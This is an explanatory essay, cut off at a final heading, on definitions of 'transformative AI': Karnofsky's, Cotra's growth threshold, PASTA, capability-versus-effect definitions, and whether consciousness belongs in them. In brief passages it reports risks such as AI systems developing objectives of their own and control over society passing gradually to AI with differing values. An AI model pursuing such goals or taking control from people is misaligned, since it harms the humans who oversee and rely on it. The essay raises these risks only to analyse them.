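# Defining transformative AI by what it can do, and what the definition does to risk arguments

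## What "transformative AI" means and where the term came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes, or could cause, a change in human life as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the usual definition in 2016. Forecasters, funders and researchers who work on the risks of AI have used it since. The name is unrelated to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, according to the introductory site AISafety.info.

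A term like "transformative AI" is useful because "advanced AI" is too vague to argue about. Two people can give different dates for its arrival, or different odds that it ends in disaster, because they have different systems in mind. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model Astra might amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found that specialists disagreed by years about when AGI arrives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that it arrived with the early language models, since predicting text takes broad knowledge of the world. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent one would not have to read the entire internet first. Because they apply different standards, the two could agree on every test score and still disagree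 about whether AGI exists.

The definition used in a forecast can move the predicted date by decades. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite this 69-year gap as evidence that definitions drive part of the disagreement about dates. They add that much disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same definition, and that people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

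### Karnofsky's two definitions

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or an even larger one. Karnofsky thought this left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of three descriptions.

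One description covers AI systems that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop some other technology. That technology would later get the main credit for a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's candidates for such technologies included very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and a much greater ability to modify the human body and brain. "Unaided" describes what the systems could do, so human scientists might well keep working with them, and the mixed team might be faster. Karnofsky included the condition to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

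Another description covers AI that can perform, unaided and for roughly what it would cost to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, more than half of the world's wages, or both. AI could meet one of these thresholds without meeting the other. Suppose that 60 of every 100 workers farm, sew and keep shop, and that together they earn 30% of all wages. AI that could do only their work would meet the jobs threshold, while AI that could do only the work of the other 40 would meet the wages threshold. Because both thresholds are based on work in 2016, they do not rise if AI takes over a task and people move into occupations that did not exist that year.

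The remaining description covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other technology that consists mainly of AI and becomes the main driver of the transition. A surveillance network that let a government watch everybody at once, and so changed the nature of political life, would fit this description, while a fusion reactor that AI scientists designed would fit the one about science.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, but Karnofsky thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He left human-like consciousness and emotion out of both.

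### Why a grant-maker wanted the term

Open Philanthropy (which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025) chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance meant how many people a development would affect, and how deeply. The organisation also practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting that many grants would fail for the sake of a few very large successes, so its staff habitually asked about the most extreme outcome a cause could produce. In American policy, they had looked at reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky wanted to go further and ask what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether anything in a given cause could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most causes but thought it might be yes for AI. The rough definition of transformative AI more or less restates that question.

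The term also identified the main purpose of the funding. Karnofsky's companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed nearer developments such as self-driving cars, better image recognition and ordinary automation. He was willing to fund work on them, but argued that most of the cause's importance lay in the possibility of transformative AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2015 report on a first brief investigation, had instead described systems able to perform "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform". That wording defines the systems by their resemblance to people. A year later, Karnofsky wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities, for two reasons. Such systems could bring different benefits and dangers from those of AI that is generally superior to humans. He also saw many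 possible routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require engineers to reproduce most of what a human brain does. The number of routes mattered to his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because an event that can happen in several ways is at least as probable as the most likely of them.

This breadth complicates arguments about risk. Karnofsky wrote in the companion essay that a globally catastrophic accident makes sense only for certain kinds of AI, and that these don't include everything he would call transformative. So anyone who argues from "transformative AI is likely" to "an accident of that sort is likely" needs to say which kind of system they expect.

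Deep learning explains much of the timing. It is a way of training large artificial neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives the network examples, or lets it act and scores the results, then measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it, repeating the process many times. The network can learn to recognise a cat this way without anyone writing rules for doing so. Training builds the model once, while running the finished model, called inference, takes further computation for each answer. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model at once as its hardware can support.

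In AI, "compute" means computing power. Engineers measure the total work in a job in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. A machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the compute that developers use for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade.

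In 2016, AI's most striking results were in narrow areas. On a standard test of image recognition, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Karnofsky was impressed that one fairly simple method worked in so many areas. He saw a real possibility that further exploration of deep learning, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would enable AI to outperform humans in enough fields to be transformative.

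The organisation kept using the term after changing its name to Coefficient Giving. It now runs a fund called Navigating Transformative AI, which George Rosenfeld helps to oversee (*A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, 2026). EA Funds, a separate charity programme, is launching a Transformative AI Fund as its Long-Term Future Fund closes.

### How large a change the definition requires

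Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), reported that in the organisation's experience most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. He thought the mistake was natural, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was widespread and sounded like the same idea, but usually meant something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives examples of this looser usage, such as consulting firms describing how AI was transforming business and comparisons of AI with electricity. It judges that the effects visible at the time fell far short of Karnofsky's standard. The looser usage is still common. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) groups AI with steam, electricity and information technology as if they were all changes of the same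 class.

To correct that impression, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (a stand-in for technological power in general) and the share of people living in a democracy. On that chart, the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars or the later "industrial revolutions" implied by the phrase "fourth industrial revolution".

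The numbers come from Muehlhauser's longer 2017 investigation, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* Before industrialization, average life expectancy worldwide seems to have stayed between about 25 and 30 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. World output per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for living costs, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000, more than thirty times the earlier maximum. The data for some other measures are weaker. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West, and Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social life.

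He also acknowledged that he had assumed, not shown, that the industrial revolution caused the change. Others doubt that it was such a break with the past. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose income series Muehlhauser used, quotes an objection from the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who argues that human capabilities grew steadily before 1800 but incomes stayed flat because the gains went into larger populations instead of richer ones. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* plots the size of the world economy against the time it took to double. The industrial revolution falls almost exactly on the older trend, though the researchers call their analysis very crude.

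Neither point makes the change in living standards any smaller, and Karnofsky's definition relies on the size of that change. They do make it harder to restate the definition as "a break in the trend", because the break appears only on some measures. The first objection also applies to the definition's other yardstick, the agricultural revolution. If early progress mostly increased the population, a chart of income per person could miss that revolution altogether. Muehlhauser left it off his chart because most of it happened before recorded history.

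In a footnote to the clarification on Open Philanthropy's site, Muehlhauser explained that he did not necessarily expect AI to have its full impact within a few decades. He thought there was a decent chance that developments in those decades would more or less lock in that impact, much as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. At that point, the industrial revolution had barely affected world income.

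### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

Three older terms are close in meaning to transformative AI, and writers often use them interchangeably. One is AGI, which means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In 2016, Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia's definition of it as a machine that "could successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Sarma and colleagues define it in more economic terms, as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Generality is separate from skill. A pocket calculator, Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

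High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term used in expert surveys, but its definition varies. In a survey Karnofsky cited, it meant AI that could do the work of most professions no worse than an ordinary person. In the 2023 survey, it meant machines that outperform humans at every task, which is much harder to achieve.

Superintelligence is the most demanding of the three terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for an intellect far above human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard by comparing it with large organisations of people, so a machine cleverer than any individual might not qualify.

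Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be, for the most part, less restrictive than any of these terms. A system that met one of them would probably also meet the description about work, but a system can fit one term without fitting another, as the imaginary systems below show. The examples use the Wikipedia wording for AGI, the "most professions" wording for HLMI and Bostrom's sense of superintelligence.

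| Imaginary system | AGI | HLMI | Superintelligence | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does all the work of scientists and invents an energy source that remakes the world economy, but cannot teach a child or argue a court case | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does any intellectual task about as well as a good human worker, but has no body and costs $2,000 an hour | Yes | No, if most professions need hands | No | No, at that price |
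| Does most professions, employing most workers, as well as typical staff and for the same money, but fails at advanced mathematics | No | Yes | No | Detailed definition: yes. Rough definition: only if its use changes the world enough |
| Far outdoes people in virtually every domain, physical work included, and runs cheaply, but its owner keeps it sealed off and unused | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detailed definition: yes. Rough definition: no |

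Karnofsky thought AGI, HLMI or superintelligence could fail to meet his detailed definition only by being too expensive. In a footnote to the essay on Open Philanthropy's site, he called this a fairly minor discrepancy because computing tends to get cheaper quickly. Recent figures support this for work that AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a cost of $2,000 an hour would fall to about $31 after three years.

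A lower price would not settle whether the sealed superintelligence counts as transformative, because it can already do the work that the detailed definition lists but has changed nothing.

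## Choosing between effects on the world and abilities of the system

The sealed superintelligence is an awkward case because "transformative" can describe what AI has done or what it can do, and anyone defining the term has to choose. Under an effect-based definition, AI counts as transformative only once it has changed the world by a stated amount. Under a capability-based definition, a system counts as soon as it can do stated tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

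Electricity shows how far apart the dates given by the two kinds of definition can be. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* dates the first commercial power station to 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920. A definition of "transformative electricity" based on what a power station could do might have been met in 1882, at least 38 years before one based on the change in industry.

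An effect-based definition names the change people care about, but nobody can apply it until that change has happened, which is too late for a government or funder that wanted to prepare. It also mixes a system's ability with adoption, law and politics. The same software could be transformative in one country but not in another that bans it from hospitals, courts and schools. A capability-based definition avoids both problems, since testers can give a system the stated tasks before its release. But the system could pass every test and still change the world very little.

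Many published definitions fall between the two. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, cites one from the forecasting organisation Epoch AI: AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if it were widely deployed. Under this definition, someone can call a system transformative before it has changed anything, but they have to predict its effects from its abilities, and two people who agree about the abilities may predict different effects.

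### How broad, extreme and permanent the change must be

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone compared four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. In 2018, Dafoe referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but didn't explain what made a change radical. Horowitz, in the same year, used the term for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a very wide range. Karnofsky, and later Zhang and Dafoe in 2019, were more specific because they used the industrial revolution as a comparison, but they didn't explain what would make another change comparable to it.

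Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked to the history of technology for a better standard. They concluded that all transformative changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group, however motivated, could undo them with the knowledge and resources available. An attempt to eliminate electricity today would probably cause catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and trade depend on it. Transformative changes differ in breadth, which is how many parts of life they affect, and in extremity, which is how large they are for their time. Electricity changed almost every part of life, while nuclear weapons changed warfare and international relations but not most of the economy.

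They used these dimensions to separate three levels of transformative AI.

| Level | Change that the AI could bring about | Historical comparison | Possible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Wider use of AI surveillance or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate through ordinary language |
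| Radically transformative | The same, and extreme enough to alter measures of human well-being radically or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

Irreversibility alone does not make a technology transformative. The two researchers cite the QWERTY keyboard as a technology that people can no longer easily abandon, yet it has lasted for about 140 years without transforming much. Breadth and extremity must therefore distinguish such technologies from revolutionary ones, and the top level still depends on the word "radical", which the researchers had criticised in Dafoe's definition. They do specify that radical change should be looked for in measures such as health, income and economic growth.

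Their labels can also cause confusion. Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to their *radically* transformative AI, and their middle level requires much less. Convergence Analysis took its definition, "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society", largely from the middle level, but named the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. A forecast based on that wording would probably give an earlier date than one based on the benchmarks.

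All three levels concern the *potential* for change, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought nobody could be certain of a system's effects in advance. Anyone applying the levels therefore classifies a system by its expected effects, and still needs some way to estimate them.

### Economic growth as the measure

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to make the comparison with the industrial revolution more exact. Her 2020 draft report on forecasting defined transformative AI as software with at least as large an impact as that revolution, which she took to mean that the world economy would grow ten times faster. As she explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25, and annual growth would rise from about 2.8% to about 32%.

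Cotra deliberately defined transformative AI by its effect on the world. She wanted to identify what could be intensely good or bad about AI without first settling whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. She admitted that this definition lacked concreteness, so her forecast used the narrower idea of a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have the required impact if many copies of it were at work. The draft report illustrates its abilities with a "virtual professional", software that could do the range of things a person can do from a computer, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. Cotra thought this would be sufficient for transformation, though perhaps not quite necessary, since a model might be weaker than people in some areas and superhuman in others.

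The forecast depended mainly on the system's ability. In an illustrated guide to the draft report, Epoch AI suspected that Cotra would have made the same comparisons with the human brain under somewhat different definitions of impact. If so, replacing the tenfold figure with a fivefold one might have changed the definition of transformative AI more than the forecast date.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets a similar threshold. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier maximum excludes recoveries. If output fell from 100 to 60 in a disaster and then rose to 80 within a year, it would have grown by 33% that year but would still be below its earlier peak.

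Economists have also proposed a much lower threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, so it leaves out growth that comes from adding workers and machines. If it normally grows by 1% a year, the threshold is 3% to 5%. After ten years, the same inputs would produce between 34% and 63% more, compared with 10% more at the old rate. Cotra's threshold is based on total output instead, which would be sixteen times larger after ten years.

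In an earlier draft in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) note that no single point on any indicator has to mark a sharp boundary. They recommend following many indicators together, including wages, interest rates, new industries and the share of income that goes to workers.

Growth figures can also miss a large change. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, counts goods at their market prices, so a technology that makes something valuable very cheap may barely register. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion column, gives the example of drugs that AI helps to discover. Once a patent expires, the price falls towards the cost of making the pill, and the drug's contribution to GDP collapses while patients keep the whole benefit. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) finds that it would probably be hard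 to capture AI's full economic impact with current statistics, partly because they poorly reflect changes in service quality and business processes. Better statistics might not be enough, as *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* gives a worked example in which measured growth ends up at about 1.5% a year for reasons unrelated to the usual complaint that statisticians undervalue new goods.

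Defining AI as transformative only when it multiplies productivity growth also makes the answer to "Will transformative AI raise productivity growth?" yes by definition. The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, avoided this problem at a 2025 conference. As they report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they asked participants to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out what would follow. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. The organisers took it to mean millions of systems at least as able as the world's brightest people in virtually all cognitive areas, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Because this definition describes what the systems can do, economists can still investigate how they would affect growth.

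A public statement they helped organise in 2026 also separates ability from effect. As McKendrick (2026) quotes it, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and this "could drive" a transformation larger than the industrial revolution in far less time. A reader can accept the claim about power but doubt the one about the economy.

### PASTA, a definition by scientific ability

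Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) moved towards abilities. It still defined transformative AI by its effect, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", but it concentrated on one kind of system that he thought could have this effect. He named this system PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA extends the description of automated science in his 2016 definition from the work behind one major technology to research in general.

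PASTA could be one system or a collection. Karnofsky imagined developers training some AIs to write papers, others to design experiments or manufacturing processes, others to check the results, and "manager" AIs to assign the work. No single AI would need the full range of human abilities. This is largely why he preferred the idea to AGI, a term he thought brought "unnecessary baggage" into the debate. He believed that something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

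Karnofsky's argument that PASTA would be transformative depends on a feedback loop. More researchers have more ideas, and some of those ideas make it possible to support more researchers. Today's computers contribute to research, but people still have to do some of the steps, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA systems could find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would then do the same. Karnofsky expected this to cause an explosion in scientific progress, and he warned that such systems might develop objectives of their own.

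A reader who replied to the series in an online forum found both terms confusing and doubted that anyone could ever settle a forecast about a "qualitatively different future". The reader also questioned the comparison with the industrial revolution. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, one common dating of that revolution, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Since software was essential to much of the later growth, the reader suggested, transformative AI might already be here. This objection depends heavily on the choice of dates, because most of the gains from industrialization came after 1840. But the definition still needs repair, because two reasonable choices of dates can lead to such different answers.

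Cotra's growth rate removes that ambiguity, since growth did not become ten times faster in the computer age. The reader objected that it also excludes many of the outcomes people fear. Suppose the economy grows by only 1% a year for 150 years, becoming about four and a half times larger, while control over society passes gradually to AI systems whose values differ from ours. The future would be profoundly different, but growth would never have come near the threshold. PASTA's definition does not specify how much faster science must become. The reader thought automation might advance from 90% to 99% of research at a familiar, steady pace.

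In reply, Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was vague and that he could not simply hand it to professional forecasters. He knew of no better way to point at something he considered important, and he thought PASTA made it easier to see what he meant. He also believed that some degree of automation would make science progress faster than it ever has, though he did not consider this proved.

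PASTA answers part of the objection. An observer can check whether any step of research still needs a person without relying on GDP or the dates of the industrial revolution. The word "all" also matters. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and human labour is the only limit, each human researcher can produce ten times as much as before. At 99%, each can produce a hundred times as much. If the move from 90% to 99% takes 30 years, output per researcher grows by about 8% a year, which is rapid but not explosive, much as the forum reader suggested. In both cases, total output still depends on the number of human researchers. Once AI can do everything, that limit disappears, and research can expand as fast as people or machines can build more computers.

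Progress may then run into other limits. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares the feedback loop with diminishing returns, which arise because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Using data on past progress, it finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. This evidence supports Karnofsky's loop, at least for software. Research in biology or engineering, however, requires physical work such as growing cells and building prototypes, and a chemical reaction takes just as long when a machine runs it.

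Defining transformative AI as PASTA would still leave out some of the outcomes people fear. A slow loss of human control, or a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, could happen without AI that automates scientific research. Karnofsky offered PASTA as one kind of AI that could be transformative, so this gap is a problem only for writers who treat PASTA as a complete definition.

### The premise that connects ability to effect

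An argument that starts from a capability-based definition and concludes that the world will be transformed needs two further premises, that people will use AI if it can do the work and that its use will transform society. Writers often leave these unstated. Doubt about either one lowers the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a virtual professional will exist by a certain year, a 50% chance that employers would then adopt it widely within a decade, and a 60% chance that wide adoption would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The chance of all three is 24%. Someone who reported 80% as the probability of "transformative AI" would be correct under a capability-based definition, but would badly mislead a reader who took the term to mean an effect on the world.

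The main reason to expect adoption is that employers could get the same work for less money. Software can also spread much faster than power stations did. Convergence Analysis points out that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launch. The group adds that "adoption" may be the wrong idea for AI agents that pursue their own goals, because the pace of change would then depend on those goals and the agents' abilities.

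However, trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews the research on jobs and stresses that "exposure" to AI, the usual measure of which tasks AI could affect, indicates what is technologically possible and does not predict adoption or job losses. Firms may have to redesign their work first. Laws, unions, professional licences and customers who prefer a person can delay or prevent the change.

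The claim that using such a system will transform society is best supported when automation is complete. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models and find that in many of them, fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth. The effect of partial automation is much less certain, because the remaining human tasks may slow everything else down. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by the economist Ben Jones showing that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit innovation even with unlimited AI intelligence. For example, if a research project needs 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of experiments and approvals, AI that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the total from 100 weeks to just under 41, making the project about two and a half times faster.

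Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which is not. AI that could do 95% of all tasks might leave growth almost unchanged if the remaining 5% were bottlenecks, while AI that could do fewer tasks might transform the economy if they included every bottleneck. A capability-based definition that sets a percentage of tasks should therefore also say which tasks, because the percentage alone is a poor guide to the economic effect.

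Economic models can replace the bridging premise with explicit assumptions. Anthropic has published one that converts paths of AI capability into GDP, wages and unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth rises to 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The extreme scenario is meant to represent transformative effects, yet its growth rate is only about half of what Cotra's definition requires. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points, which would be enormous by ordinary standards but also far short of Cotra's tenfold acceleration.

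### Three imaginary systems

Suppose a company builds a virtual professional that can do anything a person can do from a computer, for less than a normal salary. Legislators then keep it out of most jobs by requiring human staff in medicine, law, finance, teaching and government. The system is still transformative AI if we define the term by the ability to do remote work. It might not qualify as PASTA (a process for automating scientific and technological advancement), because some research requires physical work in a laboratory.

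An AI system that can do every remote task could still have a small effect on the economy. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* uses a language model to classify the tasks in American occupations and finds that about 34% of them can be done remotely. If the law lets AI do only a quarter of those, the system can take over about 8.5% of all tasks, and economic growth is unlikely to come close to 30% a year.

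Definitions of the "if widely used" kind leave it unclear whether a legally restricted system counts as transformative. Cotra's written definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. The system probably fails if current law applies, because using it in a hospital would bring fines instead of profit, but it probably passes if the definition ignores the law. A writer who uses such a definition should say whether it assumes current law. It also makes sense to record the ability separately, since a legislature could repeal the restrictions in a week and the software would be ready.

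AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. A successor that did this perfectly and did nothing else would speed up one science, but it would be neither a virtual professional nor PASTA, because people would still choose the questions, run the trials and make the drugs. If finding the structure used to take 10 weeks of a 100-week project, the project would now take 90.

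Under an effect-based definition, whether the system is transformative depends on what scientists do with it. If it permanently changes biology and little else, it fits Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level well. But if it leads to a cheap drug that adds decades to everyone's life, this could qualify as a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, even if GDP hardly moved. The definition would then need a rule for attribution, because the AI, the biologists and the drug companies would all have been necessary. One workable rule is to credit the AI only if the change would have come much later without it. If human researchers would have found the drug two years later anyway, it would be odd to say that AI transformed the world.

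A hypothetical government wants to watch all 50 million of its country's residents. With one human watcher for every 50 residents, each paid $10,000 a year, this costs $10 billion annually and requires a million loyal employees. An AI surveillance system costs $4 per resident, or $200 million a year, and requires almost no employees who might refuse an order. The government uses it to identify every opponent early and stays in power indefinitely.

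The system cannot do a remote worker's job or advance science, and it may leave growth unchanged or reduce it, so it does not meet the definitions given by Cotra and the economists, nor does it qualify as PASTA. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put surveillance in their narrow category, but acknowledge that its effects could be much wider if it produced a robust authoritarianism. Their top level could even include it, because that level covers the reversal of trends that had seemed permanent, and the long spread of democracy might be such a trend.

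Before any government bought the system, testers could measure its accuracy and cost but not whether it would entrench anyone, which the two researchers think depends more on politics than on technology. Two governments might buy identical systems, and one might fall to an army coup the following year. Even if the other survived, observers might need decades to tell whether its hold on power was practically irreversible. Karnofsky's 2016 definition covers this case only because it separately describes technologies such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. A definition based on work or science alone would need a similar addition.

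## Leaving consciousness out of the definition

Definitions of transformative AI usually leave out consciousness, meaning subjective experience, because a system could be transformative without it. An AI surveillance system, for example, could keep a government in power whether or not the system experienced anything. Some philosophers object that a machine without experience cannot really understand or want anything. One of them, John Searle, has concluded that such a machine could never set out on its own to destroy us.

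### Turing's test of performance

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator puts questions to a man and a woman in another room, who type their answers, and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

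In a 1949 lecture, Professor Jefferson argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view implies that nobody can know whether another person thinks, since the only way to be sure is to be that person. In practice, we assume that everyone thinks, and an examiner who wants to know whether a student understands a poem or has merely memorised it asks questions. Turing imagined a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" and could explain that "a winter's day" would also scan, but that nobody wants to be compared to one. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that kept giving answers this good. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine can think.

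A definition of transformative AI can follow Turing in replacing a question about minds with one about performance, but it doesn't need his imitation game, which rewards resemblance to people. Turing expected a machine playing the game to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy would not give it away, whereas an employer would want correct answers. A system could lose the game because its arithmetic was too accurate and still be able to do most of the world's paid work.

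### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that performance cannot show that a machine has a mind. He distinguished "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, from "strong AI", the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. (Strong AI in this sense is a claim about understanding, so it does not mean the same as AGI.)

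Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and a supply of Chinese symbols, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes back the symbols the rules specify. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough by itself to produce understanding.

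Many AI researchers replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do the work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics can insist that the program running in his head understands Chinese even though he does not, but Searle thought this assumed what they needed to prove.

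A capability-based definition applies whether or not Searle is right about machine consciousness, because he never denied that machines could perform well. Reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, he assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, and called these successes irrelevant to his questions about consciousness. So he could consistently agree that a system is transformative while denying that it has a mind.

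Searle also warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated fire burns nothing down. For much paid work, however, the customer needs only the output, and a program that simulates an accountant can still produce a correct tax return. Software can also do real damage without understanding what it is doing. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty software made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes. The firm would have lost just as much if the software had understood what a share was.

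### What Karnofsky's wording leaves open

Karnofsky left human-like consciousness and emotions out of his 2016 definitions to set aside debates that did not bear on AI's potential impact. He called the definitions "agnostic" about many comparisons between AI systems and human minds, so a system could count as transformative whether or not it was conscious. Google DeepMind researchers later left consciousness out of their scale of AGI levels for a similar reason. They regarded it as a matter of process, not capability.

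A definition that required consciousness would be very hard to apply, because experts disagree widely about which systems have it. The philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25% in 2023, according to Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) contrasts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has no doubt that current language models are conscious, with theorists who think no program on ordinary chips ever could be. Experts even disagree about what a single theory implies. Schwitzgebel reads integrated information theory as implying that some current AI systems are slightly conscious, but VanRullen lists it among the theories that rule out consciousness in neural networks on conventional hardware.

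Requiring consciousness would also distort forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a virtual professional will exist by a certain year, and a 25% chance that it would be conscious if it did. The requirement would lower the forecaster's chance of transformative AI from 80% to 20% without changing what work they expect the software to do.

A definition should say "subjective experience" if that is what it leaves out, because people also use "conscious" to describe abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that someone who asks whether a dog is conscious might want to know whether it really understands things, knows that it exists, or feels anything. Testers can measure much of what the first two questions are about, for example by checking whether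 a system finds errors in its own code or predicts the effects of its own actions. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) similarly distinguishes functional consciousness, which probably increases with a system's intelligence and therefore matters for safety, from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself.

### The deletion test

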